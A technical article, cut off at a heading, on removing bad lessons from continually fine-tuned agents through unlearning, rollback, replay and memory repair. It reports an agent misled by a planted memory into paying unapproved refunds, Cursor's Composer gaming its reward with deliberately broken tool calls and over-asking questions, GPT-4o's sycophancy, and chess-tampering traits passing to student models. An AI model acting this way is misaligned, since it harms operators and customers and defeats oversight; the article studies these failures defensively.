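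This is a serious problem for an agent whose operator fine-tunes it every night. All refund logs probably have the same layout, with fields for the customer, the amount and the approval, so after the operator unlearns the twelve bad ones, training on the next night's good ones could restore the lesson. The operator should reword the bad logs in several ways before unlearning them. Training only an adapter gives no protection, since Yoon and colleagues found that it brought the names back faster than training all the weights.

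### Methods that resist relearning

Singh and colleagues designed a method called JensUn to avoid both the damage and the relearning. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to the forget questions and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. In both cases it measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

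JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure that, unlike the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can grow without limit. The Jensen–Shannon loss also has a smaller gradient at the start of training. If the model gives the first token of "No idea" a probability of 1%, the gradient has a size of only 0.05, compared with 1.98 for the KL loss. The retain loss has no effect at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so a large early gradient from the forget loss would do harm that later training can't repair.

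With the standard 200 steps, JensUn left none of the forgotten answers and had a win rate of 48%. After 400 steps, the researchers fine-tuned the models again:

| Method | Forgotten answers given after unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

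The longer training was necessary, because after only 200 steps of JensUn, fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% of the answers. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten answers for two of the five historical topics. It then gave 5% of the answers for the other three topics after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and asked one question at a time, so the results don't cover an agent that works through a long task.

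JensUn is also poorly suited to correcting a false belief, because it trains the model to answer "No idea". The clean reference for the support agent would ask a manager about a $300 refund, and "No idea" is no better for the customer than a wrong answer. An operator could try a different target sentence, but Singh and colleagues report only one alternative, "Don't know that".

Xiao and colleagues looked for the cause of relearning inside the model. Its internal vectors vary a lot in a few directions and only a little in most others. Unlearning mainly changes the few dominant directions, and later fine-tuning easily changes them back. In their analysis, the share of the change that fine-tuning undoes in direction k after T steps is about

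1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If fine-tuning undoes 90% of the change in one direction, it undoes only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore removes the dominant directions from the forget loss, so that unlearning works on the others.

On its own, this lowered RMU's accuracy on the hacking questions after relearning only slightly, from 54.6% to 53.9%. The best result, 31.6%, came from combining it with another unlearning loss and an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. Without it, the other two together gave 37.2%.

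A model can also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences cause this. Such a defence fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model on the forgotten answers and records the change in weights, Δ. It then trains the real model so that adding Δ doesn't bring those answers back, while keeping its other answers the same. But Δ also contains ordinary learning, which the defence treats as damage and suppresses too.

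Their solution also adds Δ to an undefended copy and uses that copy as the standard for the other answers. Changes that would occur in any model then cancel out, and the training penalises only those that the defence caused. Across several unlearning methods, this reduced relearning by roughly 30 percentage points when the new data included some forgotten answers, and by about 10 points when it didn't. Accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. With the older standard, relearning was about as low, but the models learned new tasks less well than undefended models. For an agent that learns every night, the operator should check both how much it relearns and how well it learns new tasks.

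### Unlearning more than once

An operator may unlearn eight bad logs one week and find four more the next, so unlearning may have to be repeated. Park, Shin and Woo (2026) tested repeated unlearning in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*. They had an image classifier with 100 categories forget three categories in each of three rounds.

With some methods, the classifier lost more of its remaining knowledge with each round of unlearning. With SSD, the basis of Potion, average accuracy on the remaining categories fell from 68.5% after the first round to 37.9% after the third, although results varied widely between runs. Retraining kept it at about 77%. Later rounds could also reverse earlier unlearning. With one method based on gradient ascent, the classifier recognised 16.3% of the pictures from the first three categories just after unlearning them,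 but 68.8% after unlearning the next three. Removing the later categories had apparently moved the boundaries between categories so that the classifier could recognise the old pictures again.

The researchers' method, SAFER, trains the classifier to score a deleted picture's correct category below at least one remaining category. It also keeps pictures from the remaining categories in tight, separate groups. After three rounds, the classifier recognised none of the categories deleted in earlier rounds, and its accuracy on the remaining categories was still 77.3%.

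All the tests used image classifiers, so nobody knows how far these results apply to language models. Saving a copy of the model before the first unlearning is a sensible precaution. If more bad logs turn up, the operator can return to that copy and unlearn the whole list at once, instead of unlearning on top of an earlier attempt. They should then test for the old lessons as well as the new ones.

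### Corrective fine-tuning

The usual alternative is corrective fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of the right behaviour. For the support agent, these would be refund requests in which it asks a manager and waits for an answer. This method needs no old checkpoint and no list of bad examples, so it also works when no such list can be made, as with the agent that learned to offer refunds because customers gave good ratings. However, the operator has to know the right answer, whereas the methods in the RESTOR test needed only the false passages.

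Corrective fine-tuning adds a new lesson that competes with the old one but doesn't remove it. That may be enough for a simple mistake, but when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a form of it, continued training on clean images, it typically failed against targeted poison. Yoon and colleagues found that training a model to prefer refusals was far more vulnerable to relearning than the unlearning methods were.

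The correction may also be too narrow. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. Training on situations like those in one test improved scores on that test, but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. The experiments concerned broad values, but an operator correcting a single company rule faces the same risk. A model trained on fifty corrected refunds may ask for approval before giving refunds but still hand out store credit without asking.

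The operator should therefore vary the amounts, wording and kinds of payment in the examples, and include the company's reasons for requiring approval. Some examples should show cases that need no approval, such as sending a replacement for a lost receipt. Otherwise the agent may learn to ask a manager about everything. The operator should also keep some kinds of payment out of the training set and use them to test whether the agent has learned the rule or only the examples.

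## Choosing between rollback and unlearning when fine-tuning continues

An operator who fine-tunes every night has to choose a repair while new logs keep arriving. These questions narrow the choice, in this order:

1. Has the operator found all the bad examples? Replay removes only the ones on the list, so if more turn up later, the operator has to replay the same days again. If the lesson is a wrong generalisation from true examples, there is no list, and the operator has to change the reward or train on corrections.
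2. When did the first bad example enter the training, and how spread out are the rest? The first one sets the length of the replay.
3. Does a clean checkpoint exist, along with the training data since then? Without the data, the operator can only roll back or unlearn. If only the random seeds are missing, replay still works, but nobody can prove that it was exact.
4. How much good learning came after that checkpoint, and how quickly could the agent regain it?
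5. How much harm would residue do? Unlearning often leaves some, and later training can bring the lesson back. That may be acceptable for a clumsy greeting but not for payments.
6. How soon must the service resume? If customers can't wait for a replacement, the operator can serve the old checkpoint in the meantime.

| Course | When to choose it | Good learning since the checkpoint | What may remain of the lesson |
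|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollback | Little good learning came later, or the agent can regain it quickly | Lost | Nothing, if the checkpoint is clean |
| Rollback with replay | The operator knows the bad examples, and residue would be costly | Kept | Whatever unlisted bad examples teach |
| Unlearning | There is no clean checkpoint, or replay would take too long, and some residue is tolerable | Mostly kept, with some damage | Possibly a lot, and it may return |
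| Old checkpoint now, replacement later | Service has to continue | Missing until the replacement is ready | Depends on how the operator makes the replacement |

Bad lessons become harder to remove from the weights as fine-tuning continues. *Form and Function* (2026) examines training in which the optimizer keeps a memory of recent steps, and reports that deleting the influence of older data needed stronger intervention. Among the methods that didn't rely on an ideal reference run, replaying a window of training steps gave the lowest later error.

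### The refund case under two conditions

Suppose that the false rule had been in the memory store all month, so that the twelve bad logs arrived at random over the 30 days instead of on days 27 and 28. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- The operator saves a checkpoint every night.
- Each night's training uses the same number of logs, takes 2 hours and costs $100.
- Unlearning, including the search for good settings, costs as much as one night's training.
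- Finding the bad logs and testing the final model cost the same for every method, so the table leaves them out.

| | Bad logs on days 27 and 28 | Bad logs at random (averages) |
|---|---|---|
| Last clean checkpoint | End of day 26 | Around the end of day 2 |
| Learning lost in a plain rollback | 4 days | 28.2 days |
| Replay | 8 hours, $400 | 56 hours, $2,820 |
| Unlearning | 2 hours, $100 | 2 hours, $100 |
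| Later logs to check again | 3 days | 27.2 days |

The last row covers the work the agent did after training on a bad log. In the random case, there is also a one-in-three chance that a bad log arrived on day 1. The only clean checkpoint would then be the model from before the month's fine-tuning.

Replay is the better choice when the bad logs are late and close together. Unlearning would save $300 and six hours, but the next night's refund logs could bring the lesson back. The day 26 model can serve customers during the replay.

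The random case is less clear, because replay costs $2,720 more than unlearning. If we also assume that an unapproved refund costs the company $100 on average, replay recovers its extra cost if it prevents at least 28 more of them than unlearning would. The operator is also more likely to have missed a bad log when the search covers a whole month, and unlearning may handle missed logs better than replay.

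A reasonable course is to unlearn first, keep a person approving every refund, and replay once the search stops finding new bad logs. Serving the old checkpoint is unattractive here because it lacks nearly everything the agent learned that month.

A long replay also has to catch up with new work. If a day's logs take h hours to train on and there are r days to replay, a replay that runs around the clock catches up after about

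rh / (1 − h/24) hours

If each day's logs take 2 hours to process, catching up on 28.2 days of logs takes 61 hours instead of 56, because new logs arrive in the meantime. If each day's logs took 12 hours, catching up would take 28 days, and the operator would need more computers or have to settle for unlearning.

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) presents an unlearning method for models that keep training. It scores how much each weight matters to the data being kept and to the data being deleted. It resets weights that matter mainly to the deleted data to random values and frees them for the next task, so later learning overwrites what remains in them. Weights that matter to both sets get a small change that should raise the loss on the deleted data without affecting the rest.

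The researchers acknowledge that this overwriting isn't guaranteed and that later learning can reactivate what unlearning was meant to remove. Their continual-learning tests used small networks on images and touch-sensor recordings, so the results are weak evidence for a support agent.

### Products that learn from live use

Some companies update their models much more often than once a night. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns them into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and deploys it if it shows no significant regressions. At that pace, a bad lesson that nobody notices for two days can pass through nine checkpoints.

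Composer still learned some bad habits. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring. It corrected both by changing the training signal. Broken calls now count against the model, and a revised reward stops the number of edits from collapsing. Deleting examples would not have fixed these habits, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

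Replay suits this kind of training poorly because Cursor tries to train each version on that version's own behaviour, and after a rollback the recorded interactions would come from the versions it had just withdrawn. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the formula used to update Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, holds only for suggestions from the version being trained.

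Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. With that much traffic, a company could roll back the model and lose little, because the model could learn again from new interactions. A support agent that sees a few hundred tickets a day can't replace lost experience so easily.

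According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn improves its support agent by changing its prompts and retrieval settings, usually once a week. This avoids the problem because LinkedIn doesn't directly retrain the model. Each change gets its own version, which has to pass offline tests before a staged release. If a safeguard fails after that, the system can return to the previous version.

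Tests and trials don't catch everything, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. After rolling it back, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when the measurements look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates before launch.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints shorten a replay but take up storage. If the operator in the refund case had saved checkpoints only every seven days, the last clean one would have been from day 21, and the replay would have covered 9 days instead of 4. Abdullah X saved a checkpoint every 250 updates in a run of 1,266, so a replay could repeat up to 250 updates from before the bad data, about a fifth of the run.

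The best interval depends on prices. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every c days and expects p replays a month. Keeping one checkpoint for a month costs s, and replaying a day's training costs r. The last clean checkpoint is on average about c/2 days older than it needs to be, so storage and extra replay together cost

30s/c + prc/2

per month. This is lowest when

c = √(60s / (pr))

If s is $2, r is $100 and the operator expects one replay every two months, the best checkpoint interval is about a day and a half. With one replay a year, it is nearly four days. These prices are assumptions, and the formula ignores the value of restoring service sooner. When bad logs are scattered, more frequent checkpoints barely shorten the replay. Even a checkpoint saved just before the first bad log would cut only half a day from the 28.2-day replay.

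Old checkpoints are also useful for Model State Arithmetic, which subtracts an estimate of what the model learned from the bad examples. They don't seem to help ordinary unlearning methods. *Revisiting the Past* ran methods such as NPO on an earlier checkpoint and applied the resulting weight changes to the current model. This typically worked worse than running the methods directly on the current model.

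### Training on separate shards

The remaining preparations change how the operator trains the model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that sharding-based methods can guarantee removal but don't work on a model that is already trained. An operator can still use them for later rounds of fine-tuning.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, introduced SISA, the method of training one model per shard. Within a shard, the program adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one, so retraining can start partway through. With S shards and K bad examples at random positions, the average share of the data in affected shards is

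1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

For twelve bad logs and 20 shards, this is 46%, so the operator would retrain on about half as much data as when replaying a single run.

Bourtoule and colleagues also show that grouping the examples most likely to need deletion can reduce retraining. The operator could put all refund logs in one shard, so the twelve bad ones would affect only one model. But the other 19 models would learn little about refunds and could outvote the one trained on those logs.

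The speedup and the loss of accuracy both depend on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times as fast on shopping records after 8 deletions and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers after 18. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of picture, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and the share of pictures whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

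Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss of accuracy. With ten shards, accuracy on a different set of pictures fell by about 4 points for the top guess and less than 1 point for the top five. Starting from a pretrained model is also closer to an agent's situation, although writing a reply is harder than choosing a category. The time savings disappeared once there were more than about three deletions per shard. With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but there are more models to train and maintain, according to *SoK* (2026).

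### Separate adapters for each period

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, a method that reduces this burden with adapters. S3T also divides the data into shards and slices. It trains an adapter in one layer of the model on slice 1, then freezes it and trains an adapter in the next layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If slice 3 turns out to contain a bad example, the operator switches off the adapters from slice 3 onwards. The model stays in service without retraining, and one saved model replaces a series of checkpoints.

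An operator could make each slice a period of time. With six periods of five days, the bad logs from days 27 and 28 would affect only the last adapter. Switching it off would lose five days of learning, one more than returning to the day 26 checkpoint. If the twelve bad logs had arrived at random times instead, there would be an 89% chance that the first period contained at least one, in which case the operator would have to switch off every adapter.

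S3T reduces this risk by training several copies of the model on the slices in different orders. With four slices and four orders, removing slice 1 still leaves a copy that has learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. This would not help in the random refund case, where on average fewer than one of the six periods would be clean. The method also suits a fixed dataset better than nightly fine-tuning, because the operator has to train new copies whenever another period ends.

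Training in slices reduced quality only slightly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way and tested them on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Scores ranged from 3.3 points below to 1.9 points above those from ordinary fine-tuning. But every adapter was switched on for these tests, and a model gets worse as the operator switches more of them off. With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletion requests as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch.

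### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A developer can also decide before training where in the model a topic will go. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which reserves a small share of the weights for a chosen topic. Examples labelled with that topic change only the reserved weights. For some of the other examples, SGTM switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes the topic.

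The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a normally trained model did. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model that had unlearned biology through RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350, so SGTM was as resistant to relearning as strict data filtering. SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same performance on general topics.

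SGTM also tolerates missing labels. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as a normally trained model that had seen about 965,000 tokens of it. This tolerance would help an operator who finds only eleven of twelve bad logs.

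However, the developer has to choose the topic before training, so an operator who had not expected trouble with refunds would have no reserved weights to delete. Deleting weights reserved for refunds would remove the correct refund procedure along with the false rule, and the agent would have to relearn the procedure from clean logs. Shilov and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their results don't show whether an operator could add reserved weights to a large model during nightly fine-tuning.

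## Lessons held in several places or passed on to later models

An agent's weights and memory store can each put a bad lesson back into the other. Suppose the operator in the refund case replays the fine-tuning but leaves the refund skill in the store. The agent retrieves the skill and pays small refunds without approval, and that night's training on the new logs teaches the model the rule again. If the operator instead cleans the store but keeps the day 30 model, the model still tends to skip approval, and after paying a refund it may save a note that small refunds don't need approval. This note has no link to the attacker's ticket, so a trace that starts from the ticket will miss it.

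*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. A repair can look successful at first because the lesson returns only after the agent has done more work.

### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

Wang and colleagues designed a method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), that cleans the memory store first and then the weights. In the store, it works as follows:

1. Put the ID numbers of the bad records on a permanent blocklist, which the program checks during every search.
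2. Follow the provenance graph to the summaries, reflections and other items that the agent derived from those records.
3. Remove derived items that have no other source. Keep those that also depend on good records, and mark affected reflections as outdated.
4. Delete the bad records and their embeddings, and rebuild the search index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.

Step 3 can leave a bad statement in a summary that also draws on a good record, although the paper's formal definition is stricter and removes every derived item. The blocklist also can't stop the agent from saving the same claim again under a new ID number. Preventing that depends on the weights, which SBU fine-tunes to minimise

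L_retain + λT² KL(p ‖ p_random)

L_retain is the usual loss on the examples to keep. On the forget set, p is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and p_random is that of a model with random, untrained weights. T flattens both distributions, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. An untrained model gives almost equal probability to every answer, so this training makes the model unsure instead of confidently wrong. That suits private data, but it doesn't replace a false belief with the right answer, and neither does JensUn's "No idea".

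SBU cleans the store first so that the model doesn't retrieve the bad records while it is unlearning them. Otherwise the model could relearn their content during training.

The researchers tested SBU on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a store of 2,000 entries. The agent had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column shows how well someone could tell from the model's loss whether the model had trained on a question. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

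| Method | Correct on forgotten questions | Correct on new questions | Detection of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Store only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Unlearning in the weights accounted for most of the drop in correct answers. Also cleaning the memory store mainly made the deleted questions harder to detect. The paper's headline result for SBU, a 24.8% improvement in privacy, is relative to the weakest alternative method. The improvement over gradient ascent, the best alternative, was about 17%.

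An agent that had never seen the deleted questions should do about as well on them as on other new questions, so the gap of nearly 20 points may mean SBU removed too much. But on another set of exam questions, an agent whose store was rebuilt from only the good records had a similar gap. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that SBU may miss information passed between agents through a shared knowledge graph.

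### Three unlearning methods in a complete agent

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues tested whether unlearning still works once the model has a memory store and a search tool. They used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B that had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors, and had each model unlearn ten of them. One of the three methods was NPO. The others were GD, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and KL, a variant whose retain loss keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. (The method called KL in the RESTOR test is different.)

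The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. For questions about the ten authors, Llama scored 49.8 before unlearning and Qwen scored 43.6. After unlearning, the scores were:

| Model and method | Model alone | With memory | With memory and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GD | 43.5 | 44.7 | 18.8 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 15.8 |
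| Qwen, GD | 20.9 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 18.3 |

Memory raised the score in five of the six cases, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that memory can restore answers removed from the weights. But they also report that the store contained no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the retrieved text can't have supplied the answers directly, but it may have prompted the model to recall facts that unlearning had only suppressed. In one example, Qwen correctly mentioned that an author's mother was a zoologist only when it had memory.

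The retrieved text may also have helped the models phrase their answers more like the correct ones. Scores for the other 190 authors rose in all six cases, from an average of 34.9 to 56.8, a much larger increase than for the forgotten authors. The test is therefore weak evidence that memory brings back deleted facts.

The results are better evidence that testing the model alone can mislead an operator. On Qwen, KL seemed to forget the most when the model answered alone, but in the complete agent it had the highest score of the three methods. The low scores with search don't show successful forgetting, because search also lowered the scores for authors the models were supposed to remember. When Qwen had search but no memory, it gave empty answers to between 24.5% and 58% of the questions about forgotten authors, depending on the method.

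### Repairing the weights, the store or both

In their MemoRepair tests, Zhao and colleagues measured the two places separately, using an adapter that had learned to call online tools and a store of items derived from the same work. They repaired the adapter with an unlearning method called LUNE and the store by withdrawing and rebuilding the affected items. Stale use is the share of measured actions that relied on invalidated information. Suppression is how far the adapter had stopped reproducing the forget set.

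| Repair | Stale use | Suppression in the weights | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

Repairing only the weights left most of the agent's use of stale lessons in place, because it could still read the old summaries and procedures. Repairing only the store ended that use but left the weights almost unchanged. Repairing both together cost about 7% less than two separate repairs, because the shared replays and checks ran only once.

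The researchers also compared ways of repairing the weights within this system. Full retraining produced adapters that passed their checks 92.5% of the time, compared with 84.9% for LUNE and 83.6% for an adapted version of SBU. But compared with LUNE, full retraining took 8.4 times as much computing time and SBU took 1.8 times as much.

### A working order for repairs

An operator who repairs a place while something else can still write the lesson into it may have to repair it again. In the refund case, the lesson can return in these ways:

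| Place | What can put the lesson back |
|---|---|
| Context | The altered ticket, retrieved memories and the model's own replies |
| Memory store | Notes that the agent saves from its context, and summaries or skills that an affected model writes |
| Weights | Training logs from the agent's sessions |

These routes form a circle. The agent's behaviour depends on its store and weights, and both learn from its behaviour. No order of repairs is safe while the agent keeps learning, so the freeze on memory writes and fine-tuning has to stay in place. After withdrawing the affected items, the operator can work in this order:

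1. Remove the false statement from the ticket so that the agent can't read it again.
2. Put the day 26 model into service.
3. Clean the store, and use the day 26 model to rebuild the summary and the refund skill.
4. Replay the paused session with the clean model and store.
5. Replay the fine-tuning without the bad logs. This needs only the training files, so it can run at the same time as steps 3 and 4.
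6. Put the repaired model into service and test it together with the rebuilt store.
7. Allow the agent to save memories again. Resume nightly training last, using logs from the repaired agent.

If there is no clean checkpoint, the operator should unlearn the lesson from the weights before asking the model to write a new skill. Meanwhile the old skill stays withdrawn. A person or an unrelated model could also write the new skill.

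Replaying the fine-tuning before removing the old skill can be expensive. Suppose the operator spends $400 on the replay and restarts nightly training while the skill is still in use. New bad logs arrive on day 31. If nobody notices until after the training on day 33, the operator has to replay three more nights at $100 each, and the company has paid more refunds without approval.

This order follows from how lessons pass from one place to another. Wang and colleagues give a reason for cleaning memory before weights, but neither they nor Zhao and colleagues compare different orders.

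### OpenAI's goblins

A lesson can also spread beyond the agent if a company trains another model on the agent's outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example through several of the company's own models, which developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

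The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common in them as in other responses.

Besides the prompt, the explanation includes OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, one reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem.

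OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but the model's use of creature words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. When OpenAI used such outputs for further fine-tuning, the model became even more likely to use the words. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

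GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* says the published instructions forbid all six creatures by name.

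| OpenAI's remedy | Effect | What it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, although its weights still contained the habit | Symptom |
| Removing the reward for creature words | Later training no longer encourages the habit | Cause |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | Later models have fewer examples to copy | Cause, for the words on the list |
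| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5 has an order not to mention the creatures | Symptom |

None of these remedies removed the habit from GPT-5.5's existing weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references. The company gave no figures for a model trained entirely after the changes, so its report doesn't show whether the changes ended the habit.

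An operator who finds a bad lesson should therefore check which other models have used the agent's outputs, including any still in training. In the refund case, a new model trained on the support agent's transcripts counts as affected even if the company hasn't released it.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

A filter for "goblin" can work because the habit is the use of certain words. But a model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In experiments on this effect, a teacher model with some trait generates data on another subject. The researchers remove anything related to the trait, then train a student model on the rest.

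*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original study by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Student models trained on the numbers chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than untrained models did. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

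Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can pass on a preference. They instructed a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to love dolphins and had it reword statements about subjects such as microscopes. Another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same, and a filter removed words related to dolphins. Students trained on these sentences chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the teacher reworded insults about dolphins instead, the increase was still 18.1 points. A model that holds a lesson can therefore pass the lesson on through text that contradicts it.

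*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits closer to an agent's bad lessons. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Its students, trained only on its numbers, answered 23.5% of prompts with women's names in French and none of those with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player could win only by tampering with it. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

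In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text for the French rule, they needed 50 times as much data, and at most 17% of the answers to prompts with women's names were in French. A company that reuses saved transcripts has only the text, so it should expect weaker transfer than training on the probabilities produced.

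### When transfer fails

Traits often fail to pass through filtered data. Gisler and colleagues found strong transfer for dolphins and eagles, weak transfer for elephants and wolves, and no significant transfer for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal vectors by roughly the same amount in the same direction for every prompt:

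v = average of (h with the instruction − h with a neutral instruction)

where h is the model's internal vector at a chosen point. This shift slightly changes the numbers that the teacher writes. A student learns to imitate those numbers by shifting its own vectors in a similar direction, and the shift then affects its answers about animals too. When Blank and colleagues reversed the student's shift, more than half of the preference disappeared. Adding v to a model directly failed to create a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences passed to students either.

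The same direction usually means something different in another model, so transfer between models should be weak. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote the training data for a Nemotron student. The student got 9.5% of counting questions right after training, compared with 9.8% before.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than when teacher and student came from the same model. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than every student in the control group, and half of those gained at least 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

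Transfer also depends on the training method and the system prompt used in testing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues later found transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee protection.

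### Filtering by origin as well as wording

A keyword filter is still worth using because it removes examples that state a lesson openly, but it can't remove a trait that exists only as a pattern across many harmless examples. Tang and colleagues made new number sequences by drawing each number at random, preserving only how often the teacher had used each one. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. No single number reveals the teacher's preference, so a filter that examines one item at a time can't detect it.

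Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. If it has one, the company can exclude everything the model produced while it had the trait. This is safer than searching for suspicious words, but it also removes more good data.

Nightly fine-tuning is riskier than training an unrelated model because the teacher and student are nearly the same. The support agent ran on an affected model from day 28 onwards. If the operator excluded everything it wrote from then on, the replay would keep only the good logs from day 27, and the agent would lose almost as much learning as in a plain rollback.

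Such a strict rule is probably unnecessary at first. The animal experiments used teachers with strong preferences and often about 10,000 training examples, while the support model learned its rule from only twelve logs. The operator can start with the ordinary replay. If the new model still skips approvals and the search finds no more bad logs, the operator should repeat the replay without anything the affected models wrote.

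## Checking that the lesson is gone

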